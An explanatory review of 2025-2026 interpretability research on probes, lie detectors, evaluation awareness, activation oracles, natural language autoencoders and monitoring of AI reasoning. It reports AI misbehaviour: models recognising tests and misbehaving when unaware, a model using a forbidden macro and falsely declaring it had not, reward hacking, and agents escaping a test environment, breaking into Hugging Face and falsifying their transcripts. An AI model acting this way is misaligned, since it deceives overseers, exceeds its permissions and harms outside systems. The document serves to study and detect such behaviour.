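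Neurons in mixtures of experts may also look more selective than they are, because the router decides which tokens each expert receives. If an expert receives mostly computer code, its neurons will respond mostly to code. In two such models, grouping the same tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective as the router did. inneratom-ai has not run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends less on the token.

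### Legible neurons and understood networks

*Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's article on the debate, reports that one researcher called the essay a major moment in the history of science. Potts called it little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a safety research group, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but not a significant update on the state of the field.

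Goodfire's November tests partly answer Potts's objection, since they replace an impression with measurements on one model. Potts doesn't object to neurons as such, and cites the work by Arora and colleagues with approval. Cammarata conceded that some readers had taken the claims too far, and that it is an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, because Cammarata counts the neurons whose job a person can state, while Hilton measures how much of the model's working people understand. Even a good label for every neuron would not explain how the model works.

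The main thing neuron labels leave out of a language model is the connections between neurons. Qwen3-32B has 1.6 million neurons, so over a trillion pairs might affect each other. Neuron labels also leave out attention. The indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small consists of attention heads, so a perfect description of every neuron would not have revealed it. The modular addition network is a better example of understanding, because Nanda and colleagues could replace most of its neurons with formulas at once. Goodfire's simulation recovered 73% of the repairable damage from removing one neuron, and errors of that size could add up quickly across a whole network.

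Descriptions could also fail on inputs unlike those researchers used to write them. testingthewaters asked which texts Goodfire had used and suggested harder ones, including random patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt, gibberish, system prompts and jailbreaks. On this view, a useful explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. A good test would be the harmful request in scrambled capitals that Anthropic's attribution graphs failed to explain.

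Whether legible neurons make models safer is a separate question. In August 2025, before the essay, Potts (2025) wrote in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that the field had no clear safety success. His example was GPT-4o's excessive flattery, which OpenAI found and fixed without any known help from interpretability. The audits by Shone and Dunlap are a step towards such a success, but they used models that researchers had altered for the purpose. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team, which had long aimed to explain networks completely, has shifted its effort towards safety work that can produce results within 18 months.

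### The record on the five measures

| Work | Time lag | Size gap | Coverage | Compute relative to training | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bills and colleagues, GPT-2 XL | about 4 years | 360 | 1.7% of neurons | not reported | method for later automated labelling |
| Cammarata, Qwen3-32B | 18 months | about 90 | about 90% of neuron poles, by a preliminary estimate | not reported; no dictionary to train | prompted new work on neurons |
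| Tigges and colleagues, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | under a year | 80 | descriptions that predict strong activations | not reported; no dictionary to train | public atlas of neurons |
| Shone and Dunlap, Llama 3.1 8B | 28 months | 350 | sampled neurons | not reported | detection, steering and audits in experiments |
| inneratom-ai, 23 models | 20 months for Gemma 3 | about 100 for Gemma 3 27B | none; counts the neurons a model needs | not reported | check on Goodfire's result |

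The 2023 gap uses PaLM's parameter count, and the others use Kimi K3's. Cammarata's audit of Kimi K3 would have a lag of three months and a gap of 1, but the essay gives no separate figures for that model.

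## Whether probes and self-reports improve with model size

Explaining an answer neuron by neuron takes longer in larger models, but probes and self-reports (a model's own statements about its internal state) could become more accurate as models grow. If both did, researchers would learn more from each new model for the same effort.

### Measuring a probe's error

To see how AUROC is calculated, suppose a probe for lies scores three deceptive replies at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three honest ones at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The deceptive reply scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs of a deceptive and an honest reply, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89, and the error, 1 − AUROC, is 0.11.

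The error (1 − AUROC) is better than AUROC for comparing model sizes, because AUROC can't exceed 1. A rise in AUROC from 0.98 to 0.99 removes half of the ranking mistakes, while the larger rise from 0.70 to 0.80 removes a third.

Probes might work better on a larger model because its wider residual stream has more room to keep concepts apart, and the model's self-reports might also be more accurate. However, a larger model has also learned more facts. A probe can't detect whether a sentence about an obscure person is true if the model never learned the relevant fact, so a higher score may only reflect the model's greater knowledge.

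### Probe error on fixed tests

*Linear Probe Accuracy Scales with Model Size and Benefits from Multi-Layer Ensembling* (Nordby, Pais and Parrack, 2026) tested probes on 12 models with 0.5 to 176 billion parameters. AUROC rose by about 5% for each tenfold increase in parameters, with a correlation of 0.81. This linear trend can't continue for long, because going from 176 billion parameters to Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion would add about 6%, which would push a probe that already scores 0.95 past the maximum of 1. Combining probes from several layers also raised AUROC, by 29% on one deception test and 78% on another, because the best single layer varies between models and tasks.

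Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, fitted the error instead. They could not use most public datasets, where a probe often gets near the maximum with 32 labelled examples because individual words give the answer away. They built six harder datasets from pairs that differ only in the part that decides the label. One pair states that a man named Bruce Darnell served in the US Army or in the Marine Corps. They then trained probes on 20 models from five families, with up to a million labels each. With plenty of labels, the error followed

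E(N) = A·N^(−α)

where N is the number of parameters in billions, and A and α are constants fitted to each family and task. For judging truth in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, A is 0.15 and α is 0.22. The measured error fell from 0.18 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.056 at 72 billion.

With only D labels, the error is higher:

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × B / (B + D√N)

For Qwen2.5, B is 3,400. With 1,000 labels, the formula gives an AUROC of about 0.68 for a model with 7 billion parameters and 0.82 for one with 72 billion. Larger models therefore need fewer labelled examples, the main expense of a probe, to reach the same AUROC. When Wu and Wei fitted the laws to a family's smaller models, they predicted the next larger model's error to within 0.02 in 72% of cases.

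The rate of improvement varied widely between model families. A tenfold increase in size would remove about 60% of the error in Qwen3.5 but only about 20% in Ministral 3. The study left out mixtures of experts, so it is unclear which parameter count to use for them. With Qwen2.5's constants, Kimi K3 would have an AUROC of 0.97 if all its parameters count and 0.95 if only the active ones do.

Some of the gain on the truth task probably comes from larger models knowing more, since a small model is unlikely to know where Bruce Darnell served. Cooney and colleagues controlled for this in their study of lie detectors by keeping only questions that each model answered correctly when it had no reason to lie. Across 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, all four of their detectors still did better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. This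 is better evidence that lies become easier to detect as models become more capable, at least when a prompt tells the model to lie.

Two of the detectors combine a probe or classifier with a form of self-report. One asks the model whether it lied in its last message and reads the activations at its yes-or-no answer. The other asks 50 unrelated questions and looks for a pattern in the probabilities of "yes" and "no". Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of lies and honest replies classified correctly. On models trained to lie, its median fell from 0.81 to 0.65 for the direct question and from 0.85 to 0.50, which is chance, for the unrelated questions. Cooney and colleagues trained such models at only one size, 27 billion parameters, so nobody knows whether detecting trained lies gets easier with scale.

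Probe accuracy does not rise steadily with model size for every concept. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), a probe for pairings stated earlier in the prompt was near chance in models with 160 and 410 million parameters, but its accuracy was between 0.65 and 0.71 in models with 1 billion or more.

### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. It matters for safety because a model that recognises a test could behave better during it. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reported that this ability follows a power law in model size across 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers built a steering vector from test and deployment prompts and used it as a probe on a separate set of 400 prompts.

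Several choices favoured a smooth trend. The score was the AUROC's distance from 0.5 in either direction, so a probe that ranked most pairs the wrong way round could still score well. The researchers reported each model's best layer. They also left the Qwen models, whose results did not rise with size, out of the main analysis because of anomalies that they linked to contaminated training data.

*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) repeated the measurement with more model sizes per family. Two checks found no sign that Qwen had memorised the test questions.

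| Family | Parameters (billions) | Best AUROC, in order of size |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7, 14, 32 | 0.71, 0.79, 0.79, 0.69, 0.75, 0.73 |
| Gemma 2 | 2, 9, 27 | 0.76, 0.66, 0.59 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1, 3 | 0.87, 0.69 |

Probe scores do not rise steadily with model size in any of the three families, and they decline in Gemma 2. Manek also found that the best layer moves from near the end of the network in smaller Qwen and Gemma models to much earlier in the largest ones, and suggested that larger models may represent the distinction more abstractly. There is a simpler explanation for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, whose best probe reads the residual stream as it enters the first of 48 layers, before any attention head or neuron has added to it. A probe there can detect only which words the prompt contains, so its score is weak evidence of awareness.

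### Lie detectors in training

FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, tested whether a probe can keep models honest during preference learning. In this kind of training, a labeller chooses the better of two replies, and the model learns to produce replies the labeller would choose. A cheap labeller may fall for plausible lies, so the method, called SOLiD, runs a probe on each reply and sends only suspicious ones to an expensive labeller. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, simulated a cheap labeller that preferred an undetected lie to the truth 73% of the time.

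With the probe set to catch 99% of lies, the share of replies that were deceptive and undetected after training fell from 34% for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to 14% for the 405-billion-parameter one. Better probes explain little of this drop, because their AUROC was above 0.98 at every size. Larger models were already less deceptive before the reinforcement learning stage, and in the researchers' regression that factor had about as much weight as the reward signal. The result is therefore encouraging for training large models, though it is weak evidence that they are easier to interpret.

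The method is also sensitive to the probe's training data. When Hollinsworth and colleagues trained the probe on a different set of lies and adjusted it to catch 90% of them, the share of honest replies it wrongly flagged rose from 0.3% to 3.7% for Llama and from 1.9% to at least 43% for Qwen. At the Qwen rate, the expensive labeller would have to read nearly half of all honest replies.

### Changes of style and dataset

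*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) examined this sensitivity in Google's Gemma 3 models with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. The probes learned to distinguish replies written under honest instructions from those written under dishonest ones. On ordinary test data, their AUROC was at least 0.998 at every size. The study then had the models answer in eight styles, including pirate, Shakespearean and sarcastic.

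| Probe's training data | Test data | 4 billion (mean AUROC) | 27 billion (mean AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral style | Eight new styles | 0.759 | 0.485 |
| Neutral and four styles | The other four styles | 0.979 | 0.983 |

The bottom row suggests that the decline in the top row came from narrow training data, not from larger models being harder to monitor, since it disappeared once the probe was trained on more varied data. Larger models may give a probe more incidental patterns to learn, but they still carry the signal. However, the researchers retrained the probes at only two sizes. Between 29% and 41% of the replies labelled deceptive may also not have been lies, because the models sometimes answered correctly when told not to, so the probe may detect the instruction to answer incorrectly more than the lie itself.

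The study also tested whether larger models represent concepts more cleanly. Classifiers trained on only the single direction along which activations varied most had AUROCs of 0.61, 0.66, 0.80 and 0.67, in order of model size. With five directions, every model scored above 0.90. An ordinary linear probe also uses one direction but can choose it freely, so the result shows only that deception did not become the main source of variation as the models grew.

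A small 2026 test on Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters found a similar split, using the 70-billion-parameter model's replies from Apollo Research's deception study. For probes trained and tested on the same kind of deception, AUROC rose from 0.86 to 0.91 to 0.94 across three Llama sizes. Across 30 transfers between kinds of deception, including on Gemma models, AUROC averaged 0.47. At every size tested, probes trained on role-play gave higher deception scores to honest replies than to replies in which the model deliberately underperformed.

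### Concept injection

A model that could report its own state accurately would save researchers from choosing a concept and labelling examples. The difficulty is checking the report. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, a study first published in October 2025, solved this by putting a known concept into the model and asking about it:

1. Record the activations on "Tell me about dust" just before the model replies, and subtract the average for the same prompt with other words. This gives a steering vector for "dust".
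2. Tell the model that researchers may inject thoughts into its activations, and ask whether it detects one.
3. Add the vector at one layer while the model answers.
4. Count a success only if the reply is coherent, reports an injected thought before mentioning the word, and identifies it correctly.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was roughly two-thirds of the way through the network. None of the production models claimed to detect anything in 100 trials without an injection. Injecting the vectors during unrelated yes-or-no questions did not make Opus 4.1 say "yes" more often, so the vectors were not simply making it more agreeable.

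Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, the most capable of the nine production models tested, did best. Among the other seven, capability did not predict performance well. Base models' success rate was no higher than their false alarm rate, so the training that turns them into assistants matters as well as size.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that removing the direction associated with refusals from Gemma 3 27B raised the rate at which it both detected and named an injected concept from 4.6% to 24.1%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. The new detection rate is about as high as Opus 4.1's in a separate study, which used different concepts and settings. Differences between Claude models may therefore partly reflect how willing each one is to discuss its internal state. A model's answers can also understate what it detects. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports that the detection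 signal appears in the middle layers and weakens in the final ones.

Some evidence suggests that self-reports improve with model size. The 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 detected injections more often than Gemma 3 27B, including when it had to answer in a rigid format. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports that three Gemma 4 models of increasing size were about 85%, 90% and 95% accurate at comparing the strength of injections.

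These abilities are narrower than general self-report. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) found that models often detect an injection but name the wrong concept. Such a report could signal that something unusual has happened, but could not explain what. Injected vectors are also unlike anything that occurs in normal use, so success on concept injection would not show that a larger model describes its arithmetic more accurately than Claude 3.5 Haiku did.

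### Better scores and more to monitor

Most of these trends come from a few families, mainly Llama, Qwen and Gemma. Newer and larger models also differ in data and training, so a trend line across families mixes the effect of size with the effects of those differences. The within-family results are more informative, but they conflict. Probe error falls steadily with size in Wu and Wei's datasets, while evaluation awareness in Gemma 2 falls instead of rising.

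Even a real improvement on a fixed test may not reduce the work of monitoring. Suppose a probe wrongly flags 1% of a million conversations, or 10,000. On a larger model, the rate falls to 0.6%, but people use that model for three million conversations, so reviewers have 18,000 false alarms to read. The larger model may also do longer and harder tasks, in which deception is more difficult to recognise and label.

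| Work | Time lag | Size gap | Coverage | Compute relative to training | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Wei, Qwen2.5 up to 72 billion | about 2 years | about 40 | six properties | negligible | planning labels for new probes |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues, Llama up to 405 billion | about 2 years | about 2.5 | one property | not reported; retrained each model | experiments in honest training |
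| Cooney and colleagues, up to 1 trillion | months for the newest models | about 1 | one property | negligible | public test sets and detectors |
| *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Gemma 3 27B | 14 months | about 40 | one property | negligible | advice on training data |
| Lindsey, Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 months | unknown; size undisclosed | about 20% of injected concepts | negligible | basis for later introspection research |

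The gap for Wu and Wei uses Kimi K3, and the other known gaps use 1 trillion parameters.

### What a fair scaling test would need

A better test would start with a controlled family of models like Pythia and add mixture-of-experts models. For each model, researchers would keep only the questions it can answer correctly, as Cooney and colleagues did, so that they do not mistake gains in knowledge for gains in legibility. They would train every probe on the same number of labels, drawn from several styles and datasets, and test it on different styles and datasets.

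Deeper models also have more layers to choose from, so the best layer is more likely to owe its score partly to chance. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) found that choosing the best layer on the test data instead of held-out data inflated accuracy by 0.001 to 0.019. The bias is probably larger on a test of only 400 prompts, like the one for evaluation awareness.

Researchers should report the share of lies caught at a fixed low false positive rate, alongside the error. They should also compare each probe with a monitor that reads only the text, since a probe is less useful if the text already reveals the lie. For self-reports, they should give every model the same prompts and the same amount of tuning, and test each one with and without its refusal direction.

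The test material would have to get harder as the models get larger. Replaying one model's replies through all the others keeps the text constant, but it doesn't show how well a probe detects the lies a larger model would tell. Researchers could instead collect lies from each model in the same situations, although strategic deception would still be hard to label with confidence.

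## Interpretability inside production models, 2025 and 2026

The system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safety report Anthropic published with the model in September 2025, included experiments on the model's activations. Unlike outside researchers, a developer can read a model's activations during training, so the lag between a model's release and interpretability research on it can fall to zero if the developer has methods that are quick to apply to a new model.

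### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the tests it recognised

In the December 2025 talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda describes a problem Anthropic faced with Sonnet 4.5. The model misbehaved 0% of the time in the company's tests for misaligned behaviour, but it was also much better than earlier models at recognising when it was being tested. The score therefore did not show how it would behave when it did not think it was being tested.

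To find out, Anthropic's researchers built a steering vector from prompts such as "you're in a test" and prompts telling the model it was talking to a real user, and subtracted the vector during the safety tests. Sonnet 4.5 then seemed to stop treating the scenarios as tests. Misbehaviour became more common in some of them, according to the system card, so the 0% had partly measured the model's ability to spot a test.

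The experiment leaves some doubt about how Sonnet 4.5 behaves with real users, because they talk to the unsteered model, and a vector built from so few words may suppress more than one belief. Anthropic later used the same technique in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6, at a strength that generally kept the model coherent. On six of the audit's nine safety tests, Opus 4.6 showed almost no awareness of being tested even without steering. On the other three, awareness fell steadily as the researchers increased the steering strength.

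Nanda concluded that researchers could not have done the Sonnet 4.5 study a year earlier, because weaker models did not show the behaviour clearly enough. He also concluded that the ambitious work on reverse engineering had contributed nothing to it, and that the difference between a single pair of prompts had been enough.

### Activation oracles

A steering vector is useful to someone who already suspects what is wrong. An investigator looking at an unexplained action would rather ask an open question. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, published in December, trained language models to answer such questions about another model's activations:

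1. Run the target model on a prompt and save its activations at some of the tokens.
2. Write a question for the oracle, with one placeholder token for each saved activation.
3. After the oracle's second layer, add each saved activation to the stream at its placeholder.
4. Let the oracle write its answer.

The third step rescales the saved activation v to the length of the oracle's own activation h:

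h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖

If h is (3, 4), its length is 5. Rescaling a saved activation of (0, 2) to that length gives (0, 5), and adding it to h gives (3, 9), so the oracle continues from there. Rescaling lets the oracle accept activations from any layer, or the difference between two activations, without further adjustment.

The oracle starts as a copy of the target model and trains on about a million examples. Some are questions about the target's instructions, some are yes-or-no questions about a text, and in the rest the oracle predicts the tokens just before or after the saved ones. Training took 10 hours on one H100 chip for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 and 90 hours on the newer H200 for Llama 3.3 70B, far less compute than training a large dictionary takes.

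The main tests used models that other researchers had trained to keep a secret. One set of models gave hints about a word without saying it. The oracle found the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On another task, in which a Llama model followed a hidden instruction, the oracle scored 59% and the best earlier interpretability method scored 52%. The oracle had not been trained on activations from a model altered in this way. It matched or beat every other method, including those that only prompt the model, on three of the four auditing tasks.

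However, an oracle could score well by reconstructing the surrounding text from the activation and answering from that, which anyone with the transcript could do. To check for this, Karvonen and colleagues trained models on facts about invented people and then gave them only a name. Oracles for the open models stated the right fact about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for an untrained copy, and the oracle for Claude 3.5 Haiku did so 35% of the time. The oracles could therefore recover information that was not in the text, but they usually failed to.

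The larger weakness is that oracles answer confidently when they are wrong, because nobody trained them to express uncertainty. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) reported in *Building Better Activation Oracles* that oracles also give answers too vague to check. Using better training questions, and activations from five layers instead of one, raised the overall score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance.

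A simpler remedy is to ask the oracle repeatedly. On a secret-word task, it was right 46.6% of the time. When Bauer and colleagues kept only the answers on which at least eight of ten attempts agreed, 94.3% were right, but this meant discarding four-fifths of the cases. The method is acceptable for generating leads but poor for monitoring, where the discarded cases may include the ones that matter.

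### Natural language autoencoders

An oracle's question also gives it a cue. Asked whether the model thinks the user is Russian, it can guess a plausible answer without reading much from the activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed the question. Their method, published by Anthropic in May, trains two copies of the target model together. The first, the verbaliser, receives one activation and writes a description of it. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training minimises

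average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

where h is the activation, z is the description and R(z) is the reconstruction. The verbaliser writes several descriptions of each activation, and reinforcement learning favours the ones from which the reconstructor does best. A description that omits something important gives a worse reconstruction, so nobody has to label what the activation means.

The team measured success by the share of variance explained. For example, if activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.4 from their mean, and reconstructions have an average squared error of 0.08, the share is 1 − 0.08/0.4, or 80%. The trained pairs reached 60% to 80%.

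The formula does not require readable text, so the two copies could have developed a private code. In early runs, the descriptions became garbled while the reconstructions improved. The researchers therefore began by training both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. After this step alone, the reconstructions explained 30% to 40% of the variance. The researchers then checked the finished system for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

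Anthropic used the method before releasing Opus 4.6. An early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, as if the model had classified the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the team to look for and find faulty training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the reply was still in the original language.

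In another case, the researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer is 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool, and an attribution graph confirmed this.

The audit of Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, produced a more worrying case. The model had been told not to use macros in a program, but it used one and added a variable declaring that it had not. Its written reasoning did not mention a grader, while the descriptions referred to misleading a grader.

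### Checking the descriptions

A fluent description could still be wrong, so the team tested whether editing one changed what the model did. Opus 4.6, like Claude 3.5 Haiku before it, seemed to plan the word "rabbit" before writing the second line of a couplet. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description, along with related words, and used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations. Adding the difference between the two to the model's own activations made it rhyme with "mouse" or "house" about half the time, sometimes in garbled lines. Replacing the activation entirely did not work on Opus 4.6.

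The second experiment is better evidence because the edit did not contain the answer. Opus 4.6 had to give an odd number, but its instructions revealed that even numbers would earn a reward, and it usually gave an even one. After the team changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, the model gave odd numbers much more often. However, the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

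They also returned to the problem of Sonnet 4.5. For each of 16 kinds of evaluation, they sampled 50 tokens from every transcript and counted the transcript as test-aware if any description indicated test awareness. In ten of the 16, more than 5% of transcripts counted as test-aware, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in its writing. The method flagged two of 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work, both conversations about designing evaluations. Rewriting test prompts to look more realistic generally lowered the score, and steering the model towards or away from test awareness moved it in the expected direction.

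Nobody can observe what the model believed, so these checks show only that the measure responds as it should. A score of 20% does not mean the model was 20% confident. On a test that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, the method found less awareness than the model had stated, probably because the 50 tokens sampled were too few to represent a long reply.

The method's usefulness also depends on the available alternatives. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave an AI agent a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with the hidden aim of exploiting known flaws in the system that scores its answers. With natural language autoencoders, the agent could identify the aim without the model's training data, while sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. When the agent could search only the early training data, which described the flaws, simple search worked well and the natural language descriptions added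 nothing. The aim did not appear in descriptions from an autoencoder trained at a later layer.

The descriptions contain many false statements. For a text about Korean royal records, one description included a specific source that the text never mentions. The rate of such errors stayed about the same throughout training. Statements were more reliable when they concerned the general theme or recurred across neighbouring tokens. Researchers found these patterns in claims about the input text, which they can check, and the patterns might not hold for claims about the model's reasoning.

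Computing requirements also limit the method. The final training stage for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips, or about $1,400 at the price assumed earlier for attribution graphs. Using the method after training is harder because each activation needs about 500 tokens of description. A 10,000-token transcript would need 5 million tokens of description, and the team considers describing every token impractical at roughly that length, which agents often exceed.

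### The Jacobian lens and the workspace

The J-lens, which Shone and Dunlap used to read the outputs of neurons, takes much less compute. J stands for Jacobian, the table that relates small changes in a layer's residual stream to the average change in the final stream.

Suppose a model has a stream of two numbers, and "Austin" depends on the first number of the final stream and "Texas" on the second. At a middle layer, raising the first number by 0.1 raises the final numbers by 0.05 and 0.1 on average. Raising the second by 0.1 raises them by 0 and 0.2. Then

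J = [0.5 0; 1 2]

with a semicolon between the rows. If the stream at that layer is (3, 2), reading it as though it were the final one would suggest "Austin". Multiplying by J gives (1.5, 7), which suggests "Texas". The lens shows what the activation is likely to contribute later, so it can reveal an intermediate step that the model never writes.

In 2026, Anthropic described an emergent "global workspace" in Claude that holds thoughts absent from the model's output. The term comes from a theory in cognitive science that the mind makes a limited amount of information available to many specialised processes at once. The comparison concerns how information is shared and does not settle whether Claude is conscious.

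The lens averages over token positions, so a few outliers can distort its readings. If 99 positions give a value of 2 for some entry of J and one gives −300, the average is about −1, which has the wrong sign. Kola Ayonrinde and Jack Lindsey addressed this in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* in October 2026. Their J++ lens sorts each layer's activations into clusters, calculates a separate Jacobian for each cluster, and learns how much weight to give each one, which in practice mostly means discarding the clusters that give poor readings. In the team's tests, the new lens found the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning more reliably than the original.

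Both versions use a single table for a whole layer, so they miss anything whose effect on the output varies with context. Their output is also limited to individual tokens, so a plan such as "use the macro and hide it" would appear at best as a few suggestive words, whereas a natural language autoencoder can express it in a sentence. But the lens's output is a fixed calculation on the activation, which leaves little room for fabrication. For a model as wide as Kimi K3, multiplying by J takes about 100 million operations per token, around 0.05% of the model's own computation. Converting the result into token scores adds more, but far less than generating 500 tokens.

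### Reasoning that models do not write down

These methods became more urgent because the usual alternative, having one model read another's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, was getting worse. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommended this monitoring but warned that the ability to do it might easily be lost.

By late 2026 there was evidence that AI systems were becoming harder to monitor. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much more capable than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words, according to Lindsey, who cites the model's system card. OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. On 2 December the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that its own pre-release testing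 showed several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

A model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning is not necessarily hiding anything, and may still write it out most of the time. When it doesn't, a monitor that reads only text cannot detect whether the model is hiding something. Comparisons with simple baselines have been a problem for interpretability since 2025, because reading the transcript was often as good as reading the activations. The transcript will be a weaker baseline if it leaves out more of the reasoning.

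### Investigating real incidents

Anthropic's interpretability team now also helps explain failures outside the laboratory. Lindsey mentions AI cyberattacks on real people and systems, and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. The team contributed to the company's assessments of recent cybersecurity incidents and of one during the UK institute's testing. Lindsey writes that such investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

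The investigation of OpenAI's most serious incident had no such evidence. In July 2026, agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators from the evaluation group METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) points out that they worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts that the agents themselves had written. METR found small, successful falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated and could not rule out better forgeries.

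Henry searched METR's 91-page report for "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" and found none. OpenAI had told METR that the main model involved was unavailable even to its own researchers. Neither company's report mentions anyone looking inside the model, though someone may have done so. OpenAI says its current monitoring of written reasoning would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in, had it been running. That is a good argument for monitoring text, but the agents tried to edit their own transcripts, so a second source of evidence might be useful.

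In *Models know when they're reward hacking*, published in September 2026, Goodfire reported a clear internal signal when models exploit flaws in how their work is scored, and built probes to detect it in real time. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, OpenAI and Goodfire discussed an acquisition or a partnership in late 2026, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work on neurons.

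### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

The successes with simple methods had already changed the plans of Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team. On 1 December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced that the team had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to problems that bear directly on the safety of advanced AI. Nanda had been losing confidence in the earlier goal for some time. In an interview, Robert Wiblin summarised Nanda's view as "the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead".

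One reason was the team's experience with sparse autoencoders, which had given disappointing results on harmful requests. Nanda said in the December talk that the team learned little in the first half of 2024, when it was improving measures of how well autoencoders reconstruct a model, and much more after it started asking what the technique was good for. Another reason was that most existing techniques struggle with the models that matter most, which are large, act over many steps and reason at length.

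The new procedure starts from a long-term aim, such as making a future model believe it is not being tested. Researchers then choose a proxy task, a measurable problem on a current model that resembles the aim. They first try prompting, steering, probes and reading the model's written reasoning, and develop a new method only if those fail. Curiosity-driven work continues, but Nanda's team tries to limit it to about two weeks before looking for a task that confirms the team has found something useful.

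This approach depends heavily on the choice of proxy task. A task that is easy to measure in current models might not resemble the behaviour of a more capable model, so a team could improve its scores for years without getting closer to its aim. The counterargument is that a team without any proxy task cannot tell when it is going wrong, which fits Nanda's account of early 2024.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

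Anthropic's team kept the goal of full explanation for longer. Its update of 3 December 2026 attributes the change of focus to the needs of current safety work. Lindsey cites the decline of text-based monitoring, the growing number of incidents, and the need to anticipate how training will affect a model's behaviour. The team now concentrates on detecting misaligned reasoning that the model does not write down and finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour, and continues some basic research.

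Another reason is that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text has gone better than expected, given earlier methods. The two teams have therefore reached similar positions by different routes. Google DeepMind's researchers changed course when their sophisticated tools performed worse than simple ones. Anthropic's researchers had developed a new kind of tool, itself a large language model, that was useful on the company's newest systems before anyone could explain how it worked.

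### The case for seeking a full explanation

One commenter on the Alignment Forum version of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected to the change, arguing that it is almost impossible to predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful. Newton and Darwin could not have foreseen how mechanics and evolution would change the world, least of all before they had the theories. This is a reason to fund some research without a clear application, but it does not help funders choose which research, and most such work does not lead to breakthroughs like Newton's.

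*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that interpretability is resource-intensive, so if researchers judge it only by whether it beats less demanding methods on a task, they will abandon the methods that produce understanding for whichever perform best. It faults natural language autoencoders because nobody can trace which part of an activation produced a description, and because the verbaliser can invent the reasoning it is supposed to reveal.

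This is too harsh, because in the audits the descriptions led Anthropic to find faulty training data. Still, the rigged calculator shows why the older methods remain useful. The hypothesis came from the descriptions and was tested with an attribution graph. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot reveal the algorithms a model uses. They also worry that a model may be unable to put some information into words, such as the trigger for a hidden backdoor, which a mechanistic method might detect.

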